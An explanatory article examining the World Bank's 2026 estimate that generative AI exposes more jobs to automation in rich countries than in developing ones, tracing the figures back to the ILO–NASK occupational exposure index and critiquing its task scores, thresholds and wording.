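# The World Bank's 2026 finding that generative AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than in developing ones

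## What the World Bank reported

Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content, as the models behind ChatGPT do. On 4 August 2026 the World Bank, an international institution that lends to developing countries and studies their economies, published an estimate of how many existing jobs generative AI could automate and how many it could assist. The main finding of the Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is that generative AI could automate a larger share of jobs in high-income countries (14.2%) than in low- and middle-income countries (4.5%), which the Bank also calls developing countries.

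The World Bank also reported the share of jobs in which AI would be more likely to help the worker than take over the work. This share was 16.2% in developing countries, according to the report, and 18.7% in high-income countries, according to a press release issued the same day (World Bank, 2026).

| Share of existing jobs | High-income countries | Developing countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
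| Automation exposure | 14.2% | 4.5% | 3.2 |
| Augmentation exposure | 18.7% | 16.2% | 1.15 |
| Total exposure | 32.9% | 20.7% | 1.6 |
| Little or no exposure | 67.1% | 79.3% | 0.85 |

About one job in seven in rich countries is exposed to automation, compared with about one in 22 in developing countries. The shares exposed to augmentation are nearly equal. Total exposure is 12.2 percentage points higher in rich countries, and automation accounts for 9.7 of those points.

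These are shares, so they do not show where most of the exposed jobs are. At these rates, developing countries have more automation-exposed jobs than rich ones if their combined workforce is more than 3.2 times as large. The World Bank counts 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, out of a little over 8 billion worldwide. If employment roughly follows population, that would put developing countries well above the threshold. But the World Bank's later catalogue entry for the same report gives 5.6 billion, which would put them below it.

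Exposure is the degree to which generative AI could technically perform an occupation's tasks. The report's glossary defines automation as the use of AI to do tasks that people did before, with less direct human involvement. Augmentation is the use of AI to complement people in tasks they still perform and oversee. The four percentages describe the potential for each that researchers have assigned to occupations, not what firms are doing. Automation exposure is the share of jobs in occupations that the Bank classes as "high exposure", and augmentation exposure is the share in its "medium exposure" class.

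The class applies to the whole occupation, so either every job in it counts or none does. The 14.2% figure is therefore not the share of work that AI could do in rich countries, because generative AI may be unable to do some tasks in highly exposed occupations and can do some tasks in the others.

### The report and its message

The World Development Report is the World Bank's flagship study, normally published once a year on a single development theme. The 2016 edition covered digital technologies and the 2021 edition covered data. Bank staff write the report with outside contributors, and it carries a disclaimer that the findings do not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank's board or the governments its members represent.

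The 2026 edition is optimistic about AI in developing economies. In the foreword, Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, calls AI a lifeline that these economies should grasp before it slips away, and argues that they have more to gain from it, and less to fear, than richer ones. The report advises them to adopt existing tools, adapt these to local languages and conditions, and leave building frontier models for later.

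The four figures support "less to fear" better than "more to gain". Developing countries have 3.6 jobs that AI might assist for every one that it might automate, compared with 1.3 in rich countries, but this is because so few of their jobs might be automated. The share of jobs that AI might assist is slightly lower than in rich countries. The case for larger gains rests on other evidence, chiefly the scarcity of doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers in poorer countries. The four figures also exclude predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes such as the weather and produces many of the gains that the World Bank already sees in public services. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) are less hopeful than Gill. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, the background paper for the figures, they warn that disruption may reach developing countries before the productivity gains do.

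### Income groups and occupation codes

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person, which is the income a country's residents earn at home and abroad, divided by the population. The groups are low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income. The first three make up the developing countries, which range from Ethiopia and Afghanistan to China, Brazil and Thailand. The high-income group includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

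The chart accompanying the finding covers 47 high-income countries and 90 developing ones, of which 38 are upper-middle-income, 35 lower-middle-income and 17 low-income. A single percentage for all 90 obscures differences between these income groups. Gmyrek and colleagues put total exposure in low-income countries at about 15% of employment, compared with 20.7% for developing countries as a whole.

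The Bank also revises its income lists every year. This chart uses the lists for fiscal year 2025, but other charts draw on the lists for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to the report's collection of data and code, *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026). A country near a boundary can therefore change group from one chart to the next.

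The common standard for classifying occupations is ISCO-08, the 2008 version of the International Standard Classification of Occupations. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, maintains it. Its codes have one to four digits, and each added digit narrows the occupation. The code 4 stands for clerical support workers, 41 for general and keyboard clerks, 413 for keyboard operators and 4132 for data entry clerks.

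Without such a code, nobody could produce figures like the Bank's for more than a handful of countries. One team of researchers scores each occupation, such as data entry clerk, for its exposure to generative AI, and national statistical offices separately count how many people work in it. The shared code links each score to a headcount, and adding up the headcounts of all highly exposed occupations gives a country's automation exposure. The result can be only as detailed as the less detailed of the two sources, and many countries publish employment by two-digit codes rather than four-digit ones.

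### "Amenable", "at risk", "threatens"

The report's Overview describes the jobs behind the 4.5% and the 14.2% as "amenable to automation by generative AI" (p. 14). The phrase refers to what the technology could do with the tasks in those jobs. An employer may still decide that the system costs too much or makes too many mistakes, or may automate half of a job and keep the worker for the other half.

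In its press release, the World Bank described the same percentages as jobs "at risk" and said that a job in a rich country is "more than three times as likely" to face that risk as one in a developing country. Risk ordinarily means some chance of harm, so the new wording implies a probability that automation will happen and a judgement that it would be bad for the worker, neither of which an exposure score measures.

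"Three times as likely" means that a job picked at random in a rich country is 3.2 times as likely to be in a highly exposed occupation as one picked at random in a developing country. The ratio does not compare people in the same occupation, since a data entry clerk in Germany and one in Ghana have the same ISCO-08 code and therefore the same score. It is above one because a larger share of workers in rich countries are in occupations with high scores.

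The description of augmentation shifted in the same way. The Overview describes 16.2% of jobs as amenable to being complemented by AI, while the press release says they "could see productivity meaningfully boosted". The 16.2% estimate did not involve measuring productivity, so no figure supports the word "meaningfully".

The language of risk was already in the research, though the Bank's press release attached it directly to the percentages. A few lines above the careful sentence on page 14, the report refers to an "immediate risk of disruption" that is limited to a small share of jobs, and one of its headings states that AI adoption will disrupt a small portion of the labour force. Gmyrek and colleagues describe the underlying scores as reflecting the perceived technical feasibility of automating tasks, but they also write of the most exposed occupations as facing "higher automation risks".

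TechCentral.ie's *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (2026), published the next day, went further, describing the 14.2% as jobs "under threat" and workers in wealthy countries as "much more vulnerable to job losses". The Bank did not forecast the loss of one job in seven, though a reader could reasonably conclude from this wording that it had. The figure comes with no date, no rate of adoption and no estimate of how many workers employers would dismiss.

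Other outlets were more restrained. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, described jobs as "exposed to automation", which is closer to what the researchers measured than the wording of the Bank's press release. Fitzgerald (2026), in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*, led with the opportunity for poorer countries instead of the threat to jobs.

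Gill's foreword also has a numerical discrepancy. Gill writes that less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies are susceptible to AI automation, compared with more than a third in high-income economies. The first figure loosely fits the 4.5%, but the second does not fit the 14.2%. The nearest published figure is the total exposure of 32.9%, which is just under a third and includes all the jobs that the Bank expects AI to assist. The figures on page 14 agree with the press release and are the ones to use.

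### From the chart back to the scores

The sentence on page 14 refers to figure O.6, a chart with one bar for each income group, divided into high, medium, and no or low exposure. In the note below the chart, the World Bank explains that AI is more likely to automate the jobs in the high class and to assist the people who hold those in the medium class. It adapted the chart from *Disruption without Dividend?* and a paper by Liu and Wang, and refers readers to *Disruption without Dividend?* for definitions of the exposure classes.

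*Disruption without Dividend?*, by Paweł Gmyrek of the ILO and Mariana Viollaz and Hernan Winkler of the World Bank, appeared as a World Bank working paper and, in March 2026, as an ILO working paper. They combined occupation scores with employment data for 135 countries, two fewer than in figure O.6. These countries account for 67% of the world's employment. Across them, roughly 8% of employment was in the classes they associate with automation and about 17% in those they associate with augmentation. Their total for high-income countries, about 32%, is close to the 32.9% that follows from the Bank's figures.

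The scores come from the 2025 ILO–NASK index, which the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute (NASK) built from a survey of workers, expert review and AI models' ratings of nearly 30,000 job tasks. The index sorts exposed occupations into four classes called gradients. Occupations in gradient 1 have low average exposure that varies widely between tasks, while those in gradient 4 have high exposure across nearly all tasks. The Bank calls gradients 3 and 4 "high exposure" and gradients 1 and 2 "medium exposure". According to a note in the report, the four gradients together cover about a quarter of all ISCO-08 occupations.

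Gmyrek was also the lead author of the index. The report, the background paper and the index all rely on the same set of scores, so they are not three separate findings. The background paper applied the scores to employment data, and the Bank then summarised the results by income group. If the scores are too high for some large occupation, such as office clerks, the error affects both the 14.2% and the 4.5%.

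Outsiders can check part of this chain. The World Bank publishes reproducibility packages for the report and the background paper, each with the code and the data it may share. The background paper's package, *Reproducibility package for Disruption Without Dividend?* (Segura Jimenez, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), includes the ILO–NASK scores and gradients, the ILO's tables of employment by occupation, a mapping of ISCO codes and a set of country indicators. It leaves out the household and labour force surveys that supply the most detailed occupation codes. Several of these, including the Bank's Global Labor Database, are open only to Bank staff. Others, including two international surveys of adult skills, require purchase or approval.

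The package for the report itself has the same gap. Nayyar and colleagues include the ILO–NASK scores, ILO employment tables and income-group lists. They leave out both the exposure data supplied from the background paper and the individual survey records because the licence does not allow redistribution.

Ayala (2026) ran the paper's code twice on a new computer, using restricted data from the authors, and reproduced every chart and table of results. The World Bank's reproducibility team published the review, *Disruption Without Dividend?*, under the paper's own title. The successful rerun is good evidence that the published results follow from the data and the code, but it did not test the scores, which were an input. It took place in January 2026, months before the Bank released figure O.6.

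A reader without that access can still roughly reproduce the 4.5% and 14.2% figures by combining the public scores with the public ILO tables. But the detailed tables only go down to two-digit occupation codes, which group data entry clerks with secretaries and general office clerks.

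## How an occupation is scored for exposure to generative AI

To build the ILO–NASK index, eight researchers at the ILO and NASK treated each occupation as a list of tasks, scored each task for how far generative AI could automate it, and averaged the scores. They published the index in May 2025 as an ILO working paper, *Generative AI and Jobs*. Their companion study on Poland, *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* ("Generative AI and the Polish labour market"; Troszyński, Berg and colleagues, 2025), sets out the procedure in ten steps.

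### From task list to score

The tasks came from Poland's official classification of occupations, which uses codes of up to six digits, compared with four in ISCO-08. The Polish classification lists 29,753 tasks across 2,541 occupations, or about 12 for each. ISCO-08 lists 3,266 tasks across 427 occupations, or fewer than eight for each.

The researchers asked 1,640 workers from every major occupational group to rate a sample of 2,861 Polish tasks. Respondents rated only tasks from their own group, so clerical workers rated clerical tasks. At least 20 people rated each task, which gives at least 57,000 ratings, or about 35 per respondent.

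Raters scored the task from 0 ("no automation potential using GenAI") to 100 ("full automation potential using GenAI"). The published scores run from 0 to 1, with the same meanings at each end.

The researchers then grouped the rated tasks by similarity of meaning within each major occupational group and chose 608 for review by a panel of Polish and international experts. Each expert checked the workers' ratings by adding their own. According to NASK's *How will generative AI affect the labour market?*, the panel also held several rounds of Delphi-style discussion, in which experts give their judgements, see what the others think and revise. The team used the survey and the review to correct the 608 scores, then used an automatic procedure to correct the other 2,253. The result, which they called a "knowledge repository", contains 2,861 tasks, each with a score based at least partly on human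 judgement.

The researchers then used a language model to predict a score for each of the 3,266 tasks in ISCO-08, drawing on the repository. In the supplement to their study, Troszyński and colleagues identify the model as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They compared its predictions with scores that the ILO had produced for the same tasks in 2023, and international experts reviewed and corrected the scores for the tasks where the two differed most. The reviewed scores became a second repository. The model then used both repositories to score all 29,753 Polish tasks.

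The procedure produced two indices, a Polish one with six-digit codes and a global one with four-digit codes. The replication files of Gmyrek and colleagues show that the background paper to the World Bank's figures used the four-digit scores. These global scores are averages over ISCO-08's own 3,266 tasks, not over the nearly 30,000 tasks that the index is said to draw on. The Polish list contributed to them mainly through the 2,861 tasks that people rated. The researchers could not calculate the four-digit scores as weighted averages of the Polish ones, because they had no figures for how many people work in each six-digit occupation.

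People rated about one in ten of the Polish tasks, and experts reviewed about one in fifty. The 14.2% and 4.5% figures are based on the ISCO-08 tasks, for which GPT-4 produced every initial score. Experts then reviewed the scores that had changed a lot since 2023, so they would not have reviewed a task that the ILO scored wrongly in 2023 and GPT-4 scored wrongly in the same way in 2025.

### The mean, the spread and two occupations

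Suppose that an occupation has n tasks with scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Its exposure score is the plain mean:

μ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The standard deviation measures how far the task scores spread around that mean:

σ = √{ [ (s₁ − μ)² + (s₂ − μ)² + … + (sₙ − μ)² ] / n }

A high σ means that some of an occupation's tasks are much more exposed to generative AI than others. The index uses both numbers to sort occupations into its gradients.

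Troszyński and colleagues publish the task scores of a few occupations from the Polish index. One is the invoice clerk, who has seven tasks.

| Task of an invoice clerk | Score |
|---|---|
| Issuing sales invoices | 0.75 |
| Keeping the register of customers and suppliers | 0.72 |
| Issuing corrected invoices | 0.68 |
| Filing copies of sales documents | 0.68 |
| Compiling sales registers | 0.68 |
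| Checking and approving correction notes | 0.65 |
| Organising the workstation to meet safety, fire, environmental and ergonomic rules | 0.65 |

The scores add up to 4.81, so the mean is 4.81 / 7 = 0.69. The standard deviation is only 0.03 because every task's score is close to the mean.

A roofer has 15 tasks. Analysing working drawings to decide what the job needs scores highest, at 0.35. Assessing the quality of materials and organising the site score 0.25 each, and preparing sheet metal scores 0.15. The other eleven tasks are cutting, laying, fixing, insulating and demolishing, and they score between 0.08 and 0.12. The mean is 2.06 / 15 = 0.14, a fifth of the clerk's. The standard deviation is 0.08, more than twice the clerk's, and almost all of it comes from the three tasks that involve some reading or planning.

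The World Bank's calculation counts an invoice clerk under the four-digit occupation of accounting and bookkeeping clerks, which has a score of 0.64. Data entry clerks have the highest score in the global index, 0.70. At the other end, bricklayers, refuse collectors, and collectors of water and firewood are among the occupations at 0.09. Gmyrek's *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* presents the scores in an online chart that anyone can browse.

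Moving from six-digit to four-digit occupation codes can change a score considerably. Proofreaders average 0.69 in the Polish index, which is near the top, but ISCO-08 groups them with coding clerks in an occupation that scores 0.51 in the four-digit index.

A plain mean also gives every task the same weight. Signing each page to approve it for print, one of the proofreader's ten tasks, counts as much as the first full reading of the text. *From Exposure to Adoption*, a study of European workplaces, instead uses an index that weights tasks by how often workers report doing them, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* weights them by survey estimates of the time they take.

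*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) takes the frequencies from an international survey of adult skills and uses them to score each surveyed worker. An occupation's exposure is the share of its workers who count as highly exposed.

Even with better weights, averaging task scores would have another problem. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), who use the ILO–NASK scores in *The Jagged Global Economy*, point out that averaging assumes each task adds to the job independently of the others. Tasks often depend on one another. If AI can draft every corrected invoice but a person still has to approve each one, the approval step limits how much the firm can save, and the average doesn't reflect that limit.

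### Whether the score measures technical feasibility

Gmyrek and colleagues describe the scores as "perceived technical feasibility". The scores are based on the opinions of workers and experts, which a language model extended to other tasks. None of the ten steps tested whether an AI system could do a task, such as issuing an invoice.

The workers knew their tasks well, but many may have known little about AI. In a separate survey of 2,168 Polish workers in December 2024, Troszyński and colleagues found that only 19.4% could name a generative AI tool without help, though 65.8% recognised at least one from a list. Adding experts was a sensible remedy, but it directly covered only 608 tasks.

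The question was also vague, because "automation potential" leaves the rater to decide how good the output must be, what it may cost and how much checking a person may do. Murugan and colleagues explain that raters for a widely used American index judge whether AI would halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. That test is firmer because an experiment could show that a rater got it wrong. It is hard to think of an experiment that would show that filing sales documents deserves a score of 0.50 rather than 0.68.

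Scores in the middle of the scale are especially hard to interpret. A 0.5 could mean that AI can do half of the task, or that it can do the whole task about half the time. It could also come from raters who disagreed completely, half of them answering 0 and half 100. The scores are better for ranking occupations than for measuring how much of the work AI can do, so the 0.09 for bricklayers does not mean that AI can do 9% of their work.

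Some of the published task scores look doubtful even as opinions. Organising the workstation scores 0.65 for the invoice clerk, while organising the workplace and the routes for moving materials scores 0.25 for the roofer. The roofer's task is harder, but generative AI cannot move a desk or clear a fire exit either. The model probably gave the clerk's physical chore a higher score because a clerk does it. If the clerk's task also scored 0.25, the clerk's mean would fall from 0.69 to 0.63 and the standard deviation would rise from 0.03 to 0.16. That would keep invoice clerks out of gradient 4, which requires high scores across nearly all tasks.

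The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Six of the clerk's and proofreader's combined 17 tasks score exactly 0.68, and seven of the roofer's 15 score exactly 0.10. The model seems to reuse a few numbers rather than measure each task to the nearest hundredth.

The scores still reflect real differences between tasks. The index rates issuing invoices as far more exposed than laying tiles, and invoicing is plainly closer to what a language model does. The finer distinctions and the level of the scores are harder to get right, and both matter when a cut-off decides whether a whole occupation counts as exposed.

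The researchers differ in how much they infer from the scores. NASK says the purpose is to identify where work is most likely to change, not to predict that jobs will disappear. In an interview with eTrade for all, Gmyrek said that exposure gives "a clearer sense of the transformations likely to occur in the mid-term". Both statements concern which changes are likely, not only which are feasible.

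### How far the ratings agree

Troszyński and colleagues compared their two indices as evidence that the scores are reliable. Occupations' mean scores in the Polish and global indices have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They conclude that the results stay consistent whichever set of task descriptions one uses. The main study qualifies this conclusion with the phrase "within the adopted methodology".

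The qualification is needed because the same model produced both sets of scores, so they are not independent. When it scored the Polish tasks, it also drew on the second repository, which contained the reviewed ISCO-08 scores, and some of the agreement came from them. The correlation does show that the model gives similar scores to similar work described in different words, but it doesn't measure how closely workers agreed with experts or whether either group was right.

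The correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are higher overall in one index than in the other. If every Polish score were 0.1 higher, the correlation would still be 0.92, but many more occupations would cross the cut-offs. In the global index, 51 of 427 occupations (12%) fall in gradients 3 and 4, compared with 209 of 2,539 (8%) in the Polish one. Part of this difference may reflect how finely each classification divides different kinds of work.

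Agreement between the workers and the experts is hard to interpret because the experts were verifying ratings the workers had already given, and people who see a number first tend to stay near it. A cleaner design would have had the experts score the tasks without seeing the workers' ratings.

Evidence from outside the scoring procedure is more informative. In the December 2024 survey, 29.8% of workers in highly exposed occupations expected generative AI to affect jobs in their industry considerably or completely within five years, compared with 17.1% in unexposed occupations. This matches the index's ranking, though it again reflects what Polish workers believe.

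Murugan and colleagues tested the scores by combining them with employment data to calculate each country's average exposure, then comparing that with how much people there use AI. Exposure alone accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's measure of AI adoption. But once they took account of national income and the share of workers in white-collar jobs, adding the exposure scores explained hardly any more of the variation. The test used average scores for two-digit occupations, so it could not check the finer scores.

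### A language model judging language models

GPT-4's estimates of what systems like itself could do were based partly on the human ratings and partly on its training text, which contains a lot of commentary about which jobs computers will take. If that commentary is wrong about some kind of work, the model may be wrong in the same way, and so may the workers and experts, who have read similar things. The human ratings are therefore a weaker safeguard against the model's errors than they would be if the two sets of errors were unrelated.

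*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested how much the choice of model matters by building a British index nine times, each time with a different language model as the rater. On average, workers in the two more skilled groups of occupations ranked 37 percentile points above workers in the two less skilled groups, and the gap was at least 31 points with every model. This is good evidence that another model in place of GPT-4 would also have ranked office and professional work well above manual work.

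It is weaker evidence for a figure such as 14.2%, which depends on how many occupations pass a fixed score and not only on their order. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) shows how much such a count can depend on scoring choices. Its index also relies on language models, but calibrates their scores against records of what people use Claude for. The index still required a decision about how much credit to give one class of tasks, which the paper describes as a normative choice with no empirical answer. That decision determines whether the index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the benchmark.

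### Why not the American database

Most indices of this kind use O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues prefer the ILO–NASK index. They cite a 2025 review of twelve indices by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, which found that relying on O\*NET and on fixed job descriptions makes countries difficult to compare.

Their first reason is that the Polish tasks map directly to ISCO-08. O\*NET uses American occupation codes, which researchers must translate before applying the scores in other countries, and the occupations do not always match. Avoiding that translation is an advantage in a study of 135 countries. Murugan and colleagues chose the ILO–NASK scores for similar reasons.

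The second reason is that the scores draw on a mix of evidence, while other indices rely on static job descriptions. The survey is a strength, but the scores also rely on static descriptions, some of them very old. One of the proofreader's tasks, which scores 0.68, is to check, line by line, text set on a Linotype, a machine that cast type from molten metal and that most printers gave up decades ago. The global index uses task descriptions written for a classification from 2008.

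The index records both an occupation's average exposure and how much exposure varies within the occupation. This advantage comes from the method, not the Polish data, since anyone could calculate a standard deviation from O\*NET's tasks.

The index avoids relying on the United States, but part of that gain is lost because it relies instead on Poland, another high-income country. Every worker in the survey had a job in Poland, and the tasks they rated came from a list that Polish officials had drawn up for Polish jobs. In their supplement, Troszyński and colleagues tell Polish readers with some pride that the global index carries a Polish "DNA code". That describes the origin of the ratings better than NASK's statement that the procedure goes "beyond country-specific context".

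That list also has few tasks from two kinds of work that matter when comparing rich and poor countries. Clerical work, which includes eight of the 13 occupations in gradient 4, accounts for 768 of the 29,753 tasks, or 2.6%. Skilled farming, forestry and fishing account for 684, or 2.3%, though agriculture employs 73% of workers in Mozambique. If the survey sample followed the same proportions, Polish workers rated about 74 clerical tasks and 66 agricultural ones.

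## When a job counts as automatable and when as assisted

The World Bank's finding depends on where the Bank separates automation from augmentation, because the threefold gap between rich and developing countries exists only for automation exposure. The Bank draws the line between gradients 2 and 3 of the ILO–NASK index.

### The thresholds

The index sorts occupations by the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of their task scores. μ − σ is a rough score for an occupation's less exposed tasks, and μ + σ for its more exposed ones. Each occupation belongs to the first class, from the top of the table, whose conditions it meets.

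| Class | Conditions | Typical occupations | World Bank's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5 | Data entry clerks, bookkeeping clerks, payroll clerks, financial analysts, web developers | Automation |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ μ < 0.6 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Translators, secretaries, bank tellers, software developers, accountants | Automation |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ μ < 0.5 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Graphic designers, systems analysts, shopkeepers, debt collectors | Augmentation |
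| Gradient 1 | μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Shop assistants, cashiers, market stallholders, psychologists, taxi drivers | Augmentation |
| Minimal exposure | μ < 0.5 and μ + σ > 0.4 | Lawyers, pharmacists, university teachers, waiters | Little or no exposure |
| Not exposed | None of the above | Doctors, primary school teachers, cooks, crop farmers, bricklayers | Little or no exposure |

Gradient 4 contains 13 occupations, gradient 3 contains 38, gradient 2 contains 44 and gradient 1 contains 17.

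In practice, the World Bank treats a job as automatable if its occupation's mean score is at least 0.5, however much the scores vary. The table's standard deviation condition for gradient 3 never excludes an occupation, because adding a standard deviation to a mean of at least 0.5 can't bring it below 0.5. The condition for gradient 4 could exclude an occupation, but every ISCO-08 occupation with a mean of 0.6 or more meets it. The variation only matters at lower means, where it separates jobs that AI might assist from jobs with little exposure.

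This produces some odd results near the cutoff. Coding and proofreading clerks count towards automation with a mean of 0.51, even though some of their tasks are far less exposed than others (their standard deviation of 0.20 is the largest in gradient 3). Systems analysts have a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of only 0.05, but count towards augmentation. The average standard deviation across occupations is nearly the same in both classes, at 0.10 in gradient 3 and 0.11 in gradient 2.

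Twelve occupations have means between 0.49 and 0.51. Accountants, at 0.51, are on the automation side, while accounting associate professionals, who do the more routine bookkeeping, are on the augmentation side at 0.49. Rescoring one doubtful task moved the invoice clerk's mean by 0.06, so the scores are not precise enough to justify putting these two occupations in different categories.

The published conditions also have a gap. Translators have a mean score of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If their mean rose to 0.60 and the standard deviation stayed the same, they would be too exposed for gradient 3 but would miss gradient 4, because 0.60 − 0.11 is 0.49. Read literally, the rule would then class them as "not exposed", though the researchers presumably meant such cases to stay in gradient 3. No occupation falls into this gap today, but a small update to the scores could put one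 there.

### Why variation should protect a job

The index is based on the idea that a job is a set of tasks. If AI can do nearly all of them, the employer has less reason to keep the job. If AI can do only some, the employer still needs someone for the rest, and that person can spend the time saved on work that AI does badly.

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with two technologies. Automatic telephone switching took over almost everything switchboard operators did, and demand for operators collapsed. A tool that automates expense reports for academic economists takes over one minor chore, so economists have more time for research and their employers have no reason to want fewer of them.

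The argument is sensible, but it supports counting only gradient 4 as automatable, because only that gradient requires consistently high scores. The World Bank also counts gradient 3. The ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?*, a guide to the index for general readers, describes gradients 1 to 3 as occupations "where the automation of specific tasks is limited", which would put gradient 3 among the jobs that AI would assist. Counting only gradient 4 would remove more than half of the automation exposure in high-income countries, according to the index researchers' estimates.

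Gmyrek and colleagues group gradient 3 with gradient 4, which they describe as having "growing automation risks". They write more cautiously that gradients 1 and 2 "lean more toward augmentation". The index adopted gradients in 2025 partly to move away from an earlier scheme that sorted exposed jobs into automation, augmentation and a "big unknown" between them. Pairing the gradients brings back the split between automation and augmentation, but without the "big unknown" category.

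### Four hard cases

Software occupations fall into three gradients. Web and multimedia developers (mean score 0.60) are in gradient 4, applications programmers (0.57) and software developers (0.53) are in gradient 3, and systems analysts (0.49) are in gradient 2. In a small company, one person may do all four jobs. The index's researchers expect these occupations to acquire new tasks as the tools improve. If they do, scores based on today's tasks would be a poor guide to how many programmers firms will want.

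Translators are grouped with interpreters and other linguists in one occupation, so someone who translates product manuals has the same score as someone who interprets in court. AI can draft a translation of a manual in seconds, and a publisher might then pay a translator to correct it. That job would fit the World Bank's definition of augmentation, since a person still oversees the work. But if correcting a draft takes half as long as writing one, the publisher may need half as many translators.

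Call-centre agents who answer enquiries have a mean of 0.58 and are in gradient 3, while those who sell by telephone have a mean of 0.61 and are in gradient 4. The automation label is easier to defend for these agents than for most occupations. The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an Indian outsourcing firm where AI was taking over account look-ups, standard troubleshooting and scripted replies. These tasks are a large part of the agents' work. The remaining calls, from customers with unusual problems, may occupy only a fraction of the staff.

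Car, taxi and van drivers have a mean exposure score of only 0.28, the lowest of any exposed occupation. They reach gradient 1 because adding their standard deviation of 0.23 brings the total to 0.51. Telecommunications engineering technicians have a higher mean of 0.45, but their scores vary so little that their total is 0.49, just short of gradient 1. Generative AI might help a driver plan a route or answer a customer's message, but it plays little part in the driving itself. The index does not cover self-driving cars, the technology most likely to replace drivers, so a driver can count as "assisted" while another kind of AI threatens the whole job.

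How drivers are classified affects the comparison between rich and poor countries. Gmyrek and colleagues note that machine operators are a prominent part of the augmentation group in low- and lower-middle-income countries, largely because of vehicle drivers. Car, taxi and van drivers account for 1.6% of employment in Poland and 1.4% in Guinea-Bissau, and shop assistants for 6.7% and 5.1%. Such occupations are common at every income level, which helps explain why augmentation exposure is so similar across countries. It is less clear how much generative AI could help a taxi driver.

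### Evidence from employers

Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study of American firms as evidence that the mean and the standard deviation help to predict automation and augmentation. The study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025), used online CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. The researchers identified the employees who built AI applications at each firm, then used language models to extract what those applications did. They compared descriptions of the applications with O\*NET's task descriptions. A task counted as exposed if the firm had adopted AI for something similar.

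For each occupation in each firm, the researchers calculated the average exposure of its tasks to AI and how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks. Their economic model predicts that higher average exposure reduces demand for an occupation, while greater concentration increases it because workers can shift their effort to the tasks AI has not affected.

Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more productive to begin with, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore used differences in where firms recruit. If a bank has long hired from a university that starts to produce more AI graduates, adopting AI becomes cheaper for that bank than for a rival that hires elsewhere. The resulting differences in AI adoption had little to do with whether a bank wanted, say, more analysts or fewer clerks.

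Both predictions held. A one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure reduced an occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised that share by about 7.5%. By these estimates, concentration would have to rise by nearly two standard deviations to offset a one-standard-deviation rise in mean exposure.

The overall effect was small. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed occupations. But firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people, and once Hampole and colleagues included that growth, the share of total employment in well-paid, highly exposed occupations rose slightly.

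This is good evidence that variation between tasks can protect a job, but much weaker evidence for the World Bank's classification. The data end in 2023, so they largely exclude generative AI. They also cover AI that firms had adopted, whereas the index is based on what raters thought possible. Hampole and colleagues found gradual effects, with no threshold at which AI stops assisting workers and starts replacing them. If their results carry over, a higher mean score reduces demand for workers in gradient 2 as well as in gradient 3. An occupation with very uneven scores would also be safer than its mean suggests, but the World Bank's line between automatable and assisted jobs does not take that unevenness into account.

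In a more recent test, *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) examined 283,484 British civil service job advertisements published between 2018 and 2026. They extracted 2.7 million tasks and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task AI could do (its exposure). In the second year after ChatGPT's release, roles with a mean exposure one standard deviation higher had 10.4% fewer advertisements, measured at the typical rate of three a month. Roles with more varied tasks had more advertisements, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study does not show that AI caused the fall, because the researchers could not see which departments had adopted it.

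Ledingham and colleagues follow the reasoning more closely when they sort jobs, classing roles with high, even exposure as "displacement" and those with high but uneven exposure as "augmentation". Under a similar rule, proofreading clerks would probably move from automation to augmentation.

Results from British civil service job advertisements also raise doubts about giving every job in an occupation the same label. Profession and grade together explained only 4.0% of the variation in exposure, while differences between tasks within the same role explained 65.3%. Two civil servants with the same title and grade could therefore have quite different prospects. The civil service is a single employer, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Advertisements may also describe similar work in different words, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

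### The same tool can replace or assist

Even perfect scores would not be enough to predict whether AI will replace a worker, because that also depends on demand, prices and employers' decisions. The World Bank makes a similar point with two examples. In Kenya, a chatbot added to a scarce service by giving maize farmers advice they had rarely been able to get from government officers. In India, the same kind of technology took over work that call-centre staff were already doing.

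Suppose AI cuts the average support call from ten minutes to six, so each agent can handle two-thirds more calls. If customers make two-thirds more calls because help has become quicker or cheaper, the company needs as many agents as before. If the number of calls stays the same, it needs 40% fewer. The task scores are the same in both cases, and so is the help each remaining agent gets from AI.

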